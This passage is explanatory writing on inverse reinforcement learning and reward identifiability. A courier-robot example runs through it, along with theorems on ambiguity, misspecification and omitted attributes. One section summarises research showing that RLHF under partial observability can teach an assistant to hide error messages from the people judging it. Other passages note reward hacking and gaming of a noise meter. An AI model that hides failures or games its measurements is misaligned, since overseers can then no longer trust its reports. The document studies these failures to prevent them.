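The numbers in the data sometimes make imitation possible when the graph alone does not. Suppose the action affects the reward only through a recorded quantity, and the data are enough to work out how a change of policy would alter that quantity. The imitator can then look for a policy that gives the quantity the same distribution as in the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits and reduced the distance between the imitator's rewards and the expert's from 0.19 to 0.06.

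A robot can match the courier this way, but that doesn't reveal what the courier's reward contained, including the missing term. Zhang and colleagues prove that when nobody has recorded the reward, the data and the graph cannot determine in general how much reward a policy earns.

*Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to IRL. In its version of the motorway example, the driver hears a horn that the drone's camera cannot record, and always earns a reward of 1. Every recorded combination of traffic and action therefore has a reward of 1. A constant reward fits this data, so ordinary IRL gives no basis for preferring one action, just as the even split made the courier's robot indifferent. The resulting policy earns 0.5.

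Their remedy is to find, for each action in a sequence, a minimal set of recorded variables that passes the backdoor test. If the policy uses only those variables, standard IRL algorithms can compare its behaviour with the expert's without bias from the hidden variables. Unlike plain copying, this method can improve on a poor expert if the analyst knows the general form of the reward. In an example without the horn, the expert acted at random and earned 0.5, while the IRL policy earned 1.

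More recent methods relax some of the requirements or extend the approach to harder tasks:

- Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate variables that only the expert sees from noise hidden from both expert and imitator. They use the earlier part of each trajectory as an instrument, meaning a source of variation unrelated to the hidden noise, and report better results than earlier causal methods on simulated robots.
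- Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, combine the backdoor test with two modern IRL algorithms. On long tasks with hidden variables, these did much better than earlier causal methods and sometimes better than the expert. Every method that ignored the hidden variables failed to learn meaningful behaviour.

The graph is an assumption, and *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, by Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, acknowledges that it may not be available. An analyst who has never thought of the children can still draw arrows from an unnamed hidden cause to the route and the reward. The test will then show that copying may fail, but not what the log should have contained.

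### When the person cannot see the harm

The courier who looks through the gate leaves some evidence, because the detours need an explanation. If the courier is unaware of the harm, the log contains no such evidence. Suppose a covered passage beside the courtyard also takes 4 minutes, and a nurse who works nights sleeps behind its thin wall. The courier doesn't know about the nurse and uses the passage every time. The stated reward explains this log well, so checking for a missing term reveals no gap, and there is almost nothing left to explain with MP-IRL.

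Asking people to judge the robot's runs does not help if they can't see the harm either. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method in which developers fit a reward to people's comparisons and then train a system to maximise it. In their model, a person sees observations o instead of the full trajectory ξ and forms a belief B(ξ | o) about what happened. The person then chooses between two runs by the usual formula for comparisons, but with the average reward under that belief in place of the true reward:

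V(o) = Σ B(ξ | o) · G(ξ)

G(ξ) is the true total reward of a trajectory ξ, and V(o) is how good the trajectory looks to a person who sees the observations o. Standard RLHF assumes the person saw everything, so it learns V and treats it as G.

Suppose a judge watches the passage on a silent camera, thinks a run wakes someone with probability q, and considers waking someone as bad as 10 extra minutes. The judge values a run through the passage at −4 − 10q, though it is really worth −14. Going round is worth −6, so the learned reward is higher for the passage whenever q is below 0.2. If q is 0.1, the judge values the run at −5, which is 9 too high.

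Lang and colleagues describe a software assistant that has to install two packages and can hide error messages. If the log has no message about the second package, the assistant may never have tried to install it, or the installation may have failed and the assistant may have hidden the error. If the person reading the log thinks the assistant is unlikely to hide errors, RLHF teaches it to hide them. Conversely, when a successful installation normally produces no message, a person who is too suspicious of missing messages will teach the assistant to print long logs that the person would rather not read.

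They define the two failures relative to the policy that is best by the true reward:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy looks better to the person than the best policy does, and the person overestimates its value by more on average.
- Overjustification: the person underestimates the policy's value by less on average, but the policy earns less true reward.

Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. Lang and colleagues consider the case where each trajectory always produces the same observations. They prove that if standard RLHF then prefers a policy that is suboptimal under the true reward to one that is optimal, the preferred policy must show at least one of the two failures.

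An analyst who knows the judge's beliefs can do better. If the analyst knows that q is 0.1 and that the stated reward for minutes is right, an apparent value of −5 implies that the penalty for waking someone is 10. But if the judge has never imagined that anyone sleeps there, q is zero and the judge's answers are the same whether the penalty is 10 or 10,000.

Even when the person does consider the possibility, their answers may not settle the true reward. Lang and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons and a correct model of the person's beliefs, the answers determine G only up to a constant and a set of changes they call the ambiguity. This set contains every change to G that some reward function could produce and that averages to zero under each belief the person might hold. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was set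 to hide errors. The answers therefore determine only an average of the values of G in the two cases, and a reward that strongly favours hiding errors can fit them perfectly. In the example with long logs, there is no ambiguity, so the answers determine G up to a constant.

Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with a version that uses the correct belief model in four small simulated cases. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the version with the belief model found it in three cases. In one of those three, the theory still left an ambiguity, and the researchers attribute the success to luck. They knew the simulated person's beliefs exactly, which is unrealistic, but they also prove that small errors in the belief model cause only small errors in G when there is no ambiguity.

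*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes training the reward model only on what the person observed, instead of on full trajectories, to avoid a mismatch between what the person saw and what the algorithm assumes they saw. For the courier robot, the reward model would receive the silent video but not the robot's sound recordings, so it could no longer learn that a run is good despite a noise the judge never heard. The paper presents this as a theoretical remedy. The video would still contain no evidence about the nurse.

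*RLHS* (2025) proposes asking people for feedback after they have experienced an outcome, arguing that they are much less uncertain about it then than when it is still to come. A judge who hears the nurse's complaint the next morning can mark the run down. If the nurse never finds out what the noise was, or complains to someone else, the later judgement will be no better than an immediate one.

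## What the data cannot settle and which further evidence would help

If a perfectly consistent courier goes round the courtyard on every run, we can infer only that a crossing is worse than 2 extra minutes. Penalties of 2.1 minutes and 10,000 minutes produce the same log, and a million more runs at the same site would not distinguish them. Amin and colleagues point out that any single task has this problem, because infinitely many reward functions lead to the same behaviour in it.

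Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If two reward functions lead to the same behaviour everywhere the robot will ever work, it doesn't matter which one the analyst finds. The missing term is identifiable if the data determine it up to these harmless differences, so the first step is to establish what they are.

### Differences that never matter

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines reward as a function of a state, an action and the next state. It describes three changes to a reward function that leave the ranking of all policies in an environment unchanged.

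The simplest is positive scaling, such as doubling every reward. Another is potential shaping, which moves reward from one part of a route to another:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ assigns a number to each state and γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the analyst adds a 9-point bonus when the courier arrives at the library and a 10-point penalty when the courier leaves one step later. Discounted to the time of arrival, the penalty is 9 points, so it cancels the bonus and no policy gains or loses.

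The last change, which Skalse and Abate call S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action. On the icy days described earlier, a courier on the edge of the courtyard slides into it one time in ten. The courier's choice of path depends only on the average reward over the two outcomes, sliding and not sliding, so very different rewards for each outcome fit that choice equally well.

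| Reward for staying on the edge | Reward for sliding in | Average with 1 slide in 10 | Average with 5 slides in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | −10 | −1 | −5 |
| −2 | +8 | −1 | +3 |

In the last row the courier enjoys sliding into the courtyard, and nothing in the log from ordinary icy days counts against it.

Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in an environment identically if and only if some combination of these three changes turns one into the other. They first published this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. When the two rewards must agree in more situations, fewer differences between them are harmless.

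| What two rewards have to agree on | Differences that do not matter |
|---|---|
| The best actions in one environment | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state |
| The ranking of all policies in one environment | Potential shaping, S′-redistribution, positive scaling |
| The ranking of all probability distributions over trajectories from the same starting state | Potential shaping, positive scaling |
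| The best policies in every environment, whatever known task reward is added | An added constant |

The result in the last row is from Amin and colleagues. It removes the ambiguity from potential shaping because their rewards depend on one state at a time, whereas the shaping term generally depends on two. It removes the ambiguity from scaling because the known task reward fixes the unit. If minutes keep their weight of −1 and the courtyard penalty doubles from 4.2 to 8.4, the robot will switch from crossing the courtyard to taking a detour that adds 6 minutes. This is another reason to keep the stated reward fixed and estimate only the missing term.

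Even adding a constant to the reward can change which policies are best. In Amin and colleagues' setting, time never ends, so adding 1 point per step raises the value of every policy equally. But the courier's runs end on delivery, so adding 1 point per minute to a reward of −1 per minute would remove any reason to hurry, unless the points kept accumulating after the parcel arrived.

### What a complete record of behaviour determines

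Skalse and Abate treat a model of the demonstrator as a function f that turns each reward function into a policy. The ambiguity of f is the way it groups rewards, with all the rewards that produce the same policy in one group. Even if unlimited demonstrations revealed the demonstrator's exact policy, the analyst could identify only the group, not which reward in it is the demonstrator's. This is good enough for a given purpose if every reward in the group would serve that purpose equally well.

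The theorem on ambiguity concerns a demonstrator whose probability of taking an action grows exponentially, at rate β, with the action's long-run value. If the analyst knows β, the policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Neither affects the ranking of policies, so the inferred reward is as good as the true one for choosing a policy in the environment where the analyst learned it. The same holds for the maximum causal entropy model.

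A perfect demonstrator reveals less. The record then usually determines which policies are best but not how the others rank.

These guarantees no longer hold when the environment changes. If the ice gets worse and the courier slides in 50% of the time, the three rewards in the first table no longer agree, and a robot using the last one would seek out the edge. Skalse and Abate prove that data from one environment cannot guarantee finding even the optimal policies in another if the transition probabilities differ even slightly. The same is true if the discount factor differs, unless actions don't affect what happens next.

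The library bonus shows why a small change in the discount factor can matter. If the bonus is 900 and the later charge is 1,000, they still cancel with a γ of 0.9, and the courier's behaviour shows no sign of either. With a γ of 0.89, the charge counts as only 890, so a visit to the library gains 10 points, which is more than the difference between any two of the courier's routes.

### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

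So far the analyst has known how the demonstrator chooses. Now suppose the demonstrator really turns the true reward R\* into behaviour by a rule g, while the analyst assumes a different rule f. The analyst looks for a reward R_H that explains the behaviour under the assumed rule:

f(R_H) = g(R\*)

Skalse and Abate call f robust to this error if every R_H that can arise in this way is equivalent to R\*. "Equivalent" can mean that the two have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies the same way. The definition also requires that f can explain any behaviour g produces and would give the right answer if it were the correct rule.

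By the first standard, the exponential model can be wrong about the demonstrator and still find the right best policies, as long as the demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often. By the stricter standard, the analyst can be wrong only about β. A model that assumes perfect choice fails both standards if it is wrong in any way.

The gap between the two standards matters for missing terms. Suppose a site has three routes with no hidden costs: a car park that takes 5 minutes, a path that takes 6 and a basement that takes 9. The courier takes the car park on 90 per cent of runs and otherwise tosses a coin to choose between the other two. An analyst who assumes exponential noise with a β of 1 correctly concludes that the car park is best. But the path and the basement are equally popular, so under this model they must have the same total reward. With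 the reward per minute fixed at −1, the analyst has to add a bonus of 3 for the basement, which reflects only how the courier makes mistakes. If the car park closes, a robot using this reward will be indifferent between the 6-minute path and the 9-minute basement.

How much a wrong β matters also depends on whether the analyst learns the whole reward. If so, the error rescales every term, which does no harm in the same environment. But when the analyst fixes the stated reward and learns only the missing term, the whole reward can no longer be rescaled, so the error goes into that term. This is why the courtyard penalty changed so much with the assumed β.

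### How much damage a small error can do

Skalse and Abate examine whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. They define a distance between reward functions that is 0 when the two rank all policies identically and at most 1. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward instead of the other loses only a small share of the range between the best and worst policies.

Under this measure, a tiny error in the observed behaviour can produce the largest possible error in the inferred reward. With β at 1, the courier goes round on 50.1 per cent of runs if the penalty is 2.004 and on 49.9 per cent if it is 1.996. Nobody could distinguish these rates using a realistic log, yet the two reward functions rank the routes in opposite orders and the distance between them is 1, the maximum. Skalse and Abate prove that any model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward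 has this weakness. Their main proof uses rewards close to zero, but excluding small rewards doesn't help, because potential shaping can make a reward function as large as required without altering any preference.

This result is less serious for the courier than it sounds, because a robot that chooses the wrong side of the tie loses only 0.004 minutes per run. The distance is relative to what is at stake in the environment, which is almost nothing in this case.

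Errors in the analyst's picture of the world can be more serious. If the analyst assumes even slightly wrong transition probabilities or a slightly wrong discount factor, none of the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5, which is large on this measure. Like the ice and library examples, the proofs use two rewards that look identical under one assumption and different under another.

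All of these are worst-case results. They prove that the inference fails for at least one reward function, but not that failure is common. In the library example, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor did damage only because the hidden charge was 1,000 points. With a charge of 10 and a bonus of 9, the same error would change the value of a visit by 0.1.

Skalse and Abate identify restrictions on the reward that avoid some of the trouble. If the reward cannot depend on the outcome of an action, S′-redistribution cannot change it, and if only one transition carries any reward, potential shaping is impossible. They also explain how to restrict the analysis to a set of likely rewards, which would turn a worst-case guarantee into one that holds with high probability, but they leave the details to later work. Their analysis also assumes unlimited data, so real samples add further errors.

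The courier estimate has such a restriction because it assumes the missing term is a single penalty for crossing. If the detour adds 2.1 minutes instead of 2, the estimate changes by only 0.1. It is this stable because the analyst has ruled out other terms, such as a bonus at the library or enjoyment of sliding on ice. If the courier cares about something the analyst has ruled out, the estimate can still be wrong, however stable it is.

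### Letting the robot choose the tasks

More tasks may determine the missing term when one task can't. In Amin and colleagues' repeated IRL, the person behaves optimally in every task for θ + R, where θ is the unknown reward they bring to all tasks and R is the known reward for the current one. In their driving example, R rewards the car for parking, and θ includes courtesy to other drivers, such as not boxing in the cars on either side. The person can't write θ down but can demonstrate the right behaviour. Each state's value in θ lies between −1 and 1, and one reference state's value is set to 0 because adding the same constant to every state's value wouldn't change the optimal behaviour.

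When the robot can choose the tasks, it can find θ by binary search. Amin and colleagues use an environment in which the person starts in a random state and either stays there forever or leaves for the reference state, which is worth 0. Staying shows that θ(s) + R(s) is at least 0, and leaving shows that it is at most 0. The robot sets R(s) so that −R(s) is the midpoint of the range still possible for θ(s), and each demonstration halves that range.

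The range starts at length 2, so after k demonstrations the midpoint is wrong by at most 1/2ᵏ. Seven demonstrations bring the error below 0.01, since 1/128 is about 0.008. The robot searches all the states at once, so the number of demonstrations does not grow with the number of states. But a demonstration here means the person's complete behaviour from every starting state, which is much more than one recorded run.

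The analyst can vary the length of the courier's detour. Suppose the courier always takes the better route and the penalty is 4.2 minutes, but the analyst knows only that it is between 0 and 10.

| Minutes the detour adds | Courier's choice | Remaining range for the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Crosses | 0 to 5 |
| 2.5 | Goes round | 2.5 to 5 |
| 3.75 | Goes round | 3.75 to 5 |
| 4.375 | Crosses | 3.75 to 4.375 |
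| 4.06 | Goes round | 4.06 to 4.375 |
| 4.22 | Crosses | 4.06 to 4.22 |
| 4.14 | Goes round | 4.14 to 4.22 |

Seven choices determine the penalty to within 0.04 minutes, whereas a million choices at the original site would have shown only that it exceeds 2 minutes. Instead of moving buildings, the analyst could announce a known charge for going round, which changes the task reward and has the same effect. Amin and colleagues note that changing only the environment, with the task reward fixed at zero, also works.

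A real courier makes mistakes, and in a binary search a mistake would make the analyst discard the half of the range that contains the truth. With a β of 1, the courier mistakenly goes round on 31 per cent of runs when the detour adds 5 minutes. The later choices are closer to ties, and the chance that all seven come out as in the table is about 3 per cent.

Recording several runs at each detour length and fitting them all together is better. Varying the length also separates the penalty from β, because β determines how sharply the courier switches between the two routes.

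| β | Penalty | Goes round if the detour adds 2 minutes | Adds 4 minutes | Adds 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.4 | 90% | 77% | 55% |
| 1 | 4.2 | 90% | 55% | 14% |
| 5 | 2.4 | 90% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

A few dozen runs with the longer detours would usually be enough to distinguish these three couriers, without separate calibration deliveries.

### When the environment cannot change

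Changing the task reward is not always enough. At the original site, every run either crosses the courtyard or passes the post room, so the courier's choices depend only on the sum of the courtyard penalty and any bonus for visiting the post room. The analyst therefore cannot separate the two by announcing a different charge for slow deliveries.

Amin and colleagues give a general condition in terms of x, the vector of a policy's features. If some direction v gives the same value of v·x for every available policy, no choice of task reward can reveal θ along v. For the courier, x counts courtyard crossings and post-room visits, so it is (1, 0) for one route and (0, 1) for the other. With v = (1, 1), v·x is 1 for both routes.

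They measure the variety of the available policies by a number they call the spread, the smallest singular value of the feature matrix after subtracting the average column. (This assumes at least as many policies as features.) The spread is 0 for the courier's two routes. A third route that avoids both places adds the vector (0, 0) and raises the spread to 0.58. With K policies, and suitable task rewards and tie-breaking, the error in each component of θ is then at most

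ε √((K − 1)/2) / spread

where ε is the largest loss the person tolerates before correcting the robot. For three routes this comes to about 1.7ε. One additional route therefore does what no number of further runs on the old ones could do.

### When the robot cannot choose

Usually the robot has to take tasks as they come. In this version of the problem, it proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour only if the robot makes a mistake, meaning that its policy loses more than ε compared with the best one.

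The robot keeps an ellipsoid that contains every value of θ still possible, and acts as if its centre c were the truth. When it makes a mistake, the true θ favours the person's policy by more than ε, although the centre rated the robot's own policy at least as highly. If the two policies have feature vectors x\* and x, it follows that

(θ − c)·(x\* − x) > ε

The truth must therefore lie on one side of a cut through the centre. The robot discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains. With d unknown weights, each mistake multiplies the volume by at most exp(−1/(2(d + 1))). The volume cannot shrink for ever, because no cut removes values within ε/2 of the truth. Amin and colleagues conclude that the robot makes at most

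2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

mistakes, however many tasks it meets and in whatever order. With ε at 0.01, this is 24 for one unknown weight and about 1,570 for ten.

The bound for ten weights is far above the seven demonstrations of the binary search, and part of the gap is unavoidable. Amin and colleagues prove that an adversary who picks the tasks can force any algorithm to make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. The adversary asks about one weight at a time and sets the known task reward so that both answers are equally likely. The robot gets about half the answers wrong on each pass through the weights, and each pass halves the remaining ranges. The ellipsoid method's bound is still higher than this lower bound by roughly a factor of d. The adversary is a device for the proof, and ordinary tasks should cause fewer mistakes.

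A limit on the number of mistakes does not guarantee that the robot learns θ. If every delivery is between the same two buildings, the robot may err once, copy the courier's route from then on, and never learn whether the penalty is 3 minutes or 300. It will make no more mistakes until the detour changes. Amin and colleagues prove that if no possible task could make the robot err again, its estimate of each weight is within ε of the truth. But the robot cannot ensure that it reaches that point while someone else picks the tasks.

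The method also relies on the person to notice mistakes. Amin and colleagues suggest that a failure the person doesn't notice should perhaps not count as one. This is reasonable if the aim is to avoid surprising people, but less so if it is to find forgotten harms. For example, if a robot wakes the nurse sleeping behind the passage wall, the people watching don't notice, so they never correct it.

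So far the person has demonstrated a complete policy. In a more practical version, the robot makes one run, and the person objects to any action that is worse than the best available one by more than ε. The person then demonstrates from the state where the robot went wrong. A demonstration from the beginning would often be useless, because a good courier may never get into that state. There is also a selection effect, because the person sees only the runs in which the robot erred, and the robot may have been lucky in other respects on those runs.

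A single run is a noisy sample of a policy, so the robot collects a batch of corrections before each cut. The demonstrations must be long enough to include nearly all the discounted reward, which takes 71 steps if γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01. The bound on mistakes now holds with high probability instead of with certainty, and it also grows with 1/ε², so halving ε roughly quadruples it.

### Other evidence to ask for

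Demonstrations in new tasks can provide further evidence. Designers can also write more reward functions or compare existing ones, and different demonstrators can show behaviour that one person would not.

| Further evidence | Ambiguity it can remove | What it asks of people |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stated rewards for several environments | Weights that make no difference in one environment | Write and test a reward function for each environment |
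| Comparisons between rewards | How the designer ranks behaviour that is not the best | Judge the behaviour each reward produces |
| Environments chosen to expose failure | Weights that matter only in unusual settings | Judge unusual cases and revise the reward |
| Several demonstrators | Differences that cancel for one demonstrator but not for another | Demonstrations from people who share a reward but differ in known ways |

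In the divide-and-conquer method of Ratner and colleagues, the designer states a separate reward for each environment, and the likelihoods of these rewards are multiplied. Each reward then limits the missing term. Suppose the designer's rule for a site where the detour adds 2 minutes sends the robot round, and the rule for a site where it adds 8 minutes lets the robot cross. With a β of 1 and a uniform prior between 0 and 10, the most probable penalty is 5 minutes, halfway between the two. The designer doesn't have to find one number that works at both sites. In user studies with a grid world and a robot arm, Ratner and colleagues found that people worked faster and got better results this way than when they tuned one reward for all the environments together. The method helps most when each environment involves only some of the features, because the separate problems are then easier than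 the joint one.

Asking the designer to compare rewards, as in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, can reveal more from a single environment because it shows which of several worse behaviours the designer prefers. Suppose a site has a 4-minute courtyard route, a 6-minute way round and a 9-minute basement route. If the designer's best rule sends the robot round, that shows only that the courtyard penalty exceeds 2. If the designer then prefers a rule that leads through the courtyard to one that leads through the basement, the penalty must also be below 5.

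Mindermann and colleagues select the questions whose answers they expect to reveal the most about the true reward, but someone still has to examine what each reward function makes the robot do. If every available flight leaves in the daytime, Alice can answer many questions without revealing that she dislikes overnight flights.

New environments can reveal what a stated reward leaves out, but designers tend to find the important ones by accident, after the robot has failed. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has the robot look for them in advance. The robot remains uncertain about the true reward and proposes environments where the current stated reward is likely to go wrong. The designer sees the resulting behaviour and revises the reward, then the robot updates its beliefs and proposes another environment. In a simplified driving simulation, this method improved the car's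 behaviour in unfamiliar environments more quickly.

For the courier robot, suppose every penalty from 2 to 10 minutes is still plausible. Asking the designer about a test site where the detour adds 1 minute would not narrow this range, because every candidate penalty makes the robot take the detour. A 12-minute detour would not help either, because every candidate makes the robot cut across. A 6-minute detour would split the candidates in half. But the robot can only propose sites that its simulator can build. If the simulator includes courtyards and gates but no sleeping nurses, the robot will never propose the site where the noise matters.

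Several demonstrators can help even in the same environment if they discount the future differently. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that demonstrations for the same reward can remove ambiguity that one set leaves if they involve different discount factors or sufficiently different environments. In the courier example, the hidden library bonus of 9 and later charge of 10 cancel out for a courier with a γ of 0.9. For a courier with a γ of 0.8, the charge counts as only 8, so a visit gains 1 point. With a β of 1, the hidden bonus and charge would make the second courier's odds of going via the library 2.7 times as high. Enough runs from both couriers would show whether the bonus and charge exist.

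This works only if the demonstrators share the reward being inferred and the analyst knows how they otherwise differ. Suppose one courier has a courtyard penalty of 4.2 minutes and goes round the courtyard on 90 per cent of runs, while another has no penalty and goes round on 12 per cent. An analyst who pools equal numbers of their runs sees an almost even split and infers a penalty of about 2 minutes, which is wrong for both couriers. Keeping a separate log for each courier would show that they disagree. The people who use the courtyard should then decide whose penalty the robot adopts, since more runs from either courier would not settle that question.

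## Testing the inferred reward and acting under uncertainty

An inferred reward can fit the log perfectly and still be wrong. A penalty of 4.2 for paving reproduced the courier's nine detours in ten, although the courier was avoiding people. Before a robot uses an inferred reward, the analyst can train a new agent on it, test that agent where paving and people occur separately, compare the reward with other reward functions, and measure the suspected harm directly.

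### Training a fresh agent

Many methods train a reward and an agent together. The agent can then behave well even if training on the finished reward alone could not produce that behaviour, as happened in the single-task robot-arm study. To check for this, the analyst freezes the reward, trains a new agent on it from scratch, and judges the new agent's behaviour by the true reward.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, ran this test on rewards learned from simulated comparisons. For a simulated running robot, they varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons but kept the number of comparisons the same. Longer training improved the original agents but made the fresh agents perform worse. They suspect that skilled agents supplied mostly good runs for comparison, so the comparisons gave little information about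 the poor behaviour that every new agent starts with.

In a second experiment, the agent earned reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The original agents rarely entered the outer room, and the reward network gave some places there falsely high values. Some fresh agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five reward networks, these false values shrank and every fresh agent did at least as well as its original. The true rewards in these experiments were simple, and McKinney and colleagues do not claim that averaging works on larger problems.

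The new agent should also train for longer than the original did. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, the repaired rewards reliably trained new agents from other random starting points. Longer training did no harm in the traffic and pandemic problems, but it exposed the flaw in the insulin reward.

A poor result may come from failed training rather than a wrong reward. Even a good result applies only to the environment tested. For example, a new agent trained on the paving reward would pass at the courier's original site, because it would go round the courtyard. Outside a simulator, nobody has the true reward for scoring the agent, so people have to judge its behaviour, and they will miss any harm they cannot see.

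### Separating variables that occur together

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a faulty reward that passes a test of the agent's behavior. A person prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as it should. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three.

For the paving reward, the analyst needs routes on which paving and people do not coincide. Suppose four routes take equally long.

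| Route | True penalty | Learned penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Paved, with people | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Paved, empty | 0 | 4.2 |
| Gravel, with people | 4.2 | 0 |
| Gravel, empty | 0 | 0 |

The original site has only the kinds of route in the top and bottom rows, where the two rewards agree. Testing the kinds of route in either middle row would expose the error, if the courier or someone else can say which route is better.

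*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) reports a failure of this kind in a small grid world, where the true reward was 1 for reaching a goal block. The learned reward closely matched the true one in the environment its training data came from. In another environment with the same true reward, the learned reward was close to 0 when the agent reached a goal.

This test can only separate variables the analyst has thought of. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, so even an analyst with a complete list would have to choose which combinations to try.

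### Measuring the distance between rewards

The analyst can also compare two reward functions without training any agent, but subtracting one from the other is misleading. Doubling every reward changes the numbers without changing any preferences. Two reward functions with tiny values and opposite signs are numerically close, yet they rank everything in opposite orders.

The EPIC distance, which Gleave and colleagues introduced, first removes any potential shaping. It then takes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions:

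D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. If each route in the table is a single choice, the distance between the true and learned rewards is 0 over the two original routes and 0.71 over all four. The choice of transitions therefore determines whether the distance reveals the paving error. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering all plausible transitions, including some that are impossible in the training environment.

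*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines the family of distances to which Skalse and Abate's measure belongs. These distances also remove S′-redistribution, and they bound the worst-case loss from both above and below, so that loss is small if and only if the distance is small. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC gives neither bound when the loss is measured as a share of the range between the best and worst policies. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, one of the new distances had a correlation of 0.86 with actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. But the new distances depend on the environment's transition probabilities, so the analyst has to recalculate them when the environment changes.

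According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), almost all reward functions are about 0.5 apart on its scale from 0 to 1, so a moderate distance such as 0.45 is little better than that of an unrelated reward. Distances estimated from samples can also be far too high. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90, on a scale that runs to 2, between two rewards whose real distance was 0. The estimates still ranked four rewards correctly by their distance from the true one.

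The main difficulty is that the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data, and treating a large cluster of similar rewards as more likely to be right. This can reveal an error that only one method makes. But if every method uses the same log, in which paving and people always appear together, they may all infer a reward based on paving rather than people.

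### Measuring the harm itself

The analyst could put a sound meter in the bedroom of the nurse who sleeps behind the passage wall. It would record the noise even if the courier and the people judging the runs ignored it and the reward function left it out. The other tests can detect the harm only if someone notices it. The analyst should also measure the noise during the human courier's runs, since the courier may be waking the nurse too.

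Detecting rare harms takes many test runs. If the robot wakes the nurse in 1 per cent of runs, there is a 37 per cent chance that 100 runs will miss the problem, and a 5 per cent chance that 300 will. The reward should also exclude the meter's reading during the test, because a robot rewarded for quiet readings could move the noise to a room without a meter. This test also depends on somebody suspecting that noise is a problem, since otherwise they wouldn't think to install a meter.

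### The theorem on omitted attributes

A reward can pass every test the analyst thought to run and still omit something. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* when such an omission becomes harmful. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes that a person values, s = (s₁, …, s_L). The person's utility U(s) rises with every attribute. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states are possible, and C also rises with every attribute, so the attributes compete for resources. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The robot receives a proxy utility that depends on only J of the attributes (J < L), and it keeps changing the world to increase that proxy.

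If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could increase its proxy utility by lowering one of them slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes.

Their example is a recommender system whose four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, revenue and engagement start at 2, and diversity and well-being start at 6.8, total utility starts at about 17.6. The designers reward only revenue and engagement because these are easier to measure. If the robot shifts resources evenly, utility first rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, below its starting value, when revenue and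 engagement reach 7.1 and the other two reach zero.

The main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. For every utility level u, the set of possible states worth at least u must be bounded, so that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If this holds, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually brings utility down to any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. If some such set is unbounded, there is a proxy that a robot can optimise completely while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

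Diminishing returns are the usual reason the condition holds. Suppose speed x and quiet y satisfy x + y ≤ 0, and utility is −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ. Utility is highest, at −2, when both are zero. A robot rewarded only for speed lowers utility to −3.1 when x reaches 1, and to −148 when x reaches 5. If y could not fall below −1, utility would stop falling at −3.1. If utility were x + y, each unit of speed gained would make up for the unit of quiet lost, so utility would never fall.

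The theorem does not imply that every forgotten harm is catastrophic. For example, with a courtyard penalty of 4.2 minutes, the courier robot loses at most 2.2 minutes per run by crossing. Even with the courtyard added to the reward, the theorem's conclusion still applies as long as any other attribute is missing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose three remedies:

- The robot keeps every omitted attribute at its present value. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a gain in true utility, but it is hard to preserve a large and unknown set of attributes.
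- The person changes the proxy at regular intervals. This works if the robot moves slowly enough for the person to react, does not waste resources, and does not hinder the changes.
- The robot combines the two. The person repeatedly names only the most and the least valuable attributes to adjust, and the robot holds the others fixed. With suitably curved utility and constraint functions, this converges to the best possible state.

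The paper measures an attribute's value by its sensitivity, the utility that one more unit of resources would add through it. In the recommender example, the sensitivity is 1/(2s), so it starts at 0.25 for revenue and engagement and at 0.07 for the other two attributes. The designers are right to reward revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, and should then change the proxy or stop.

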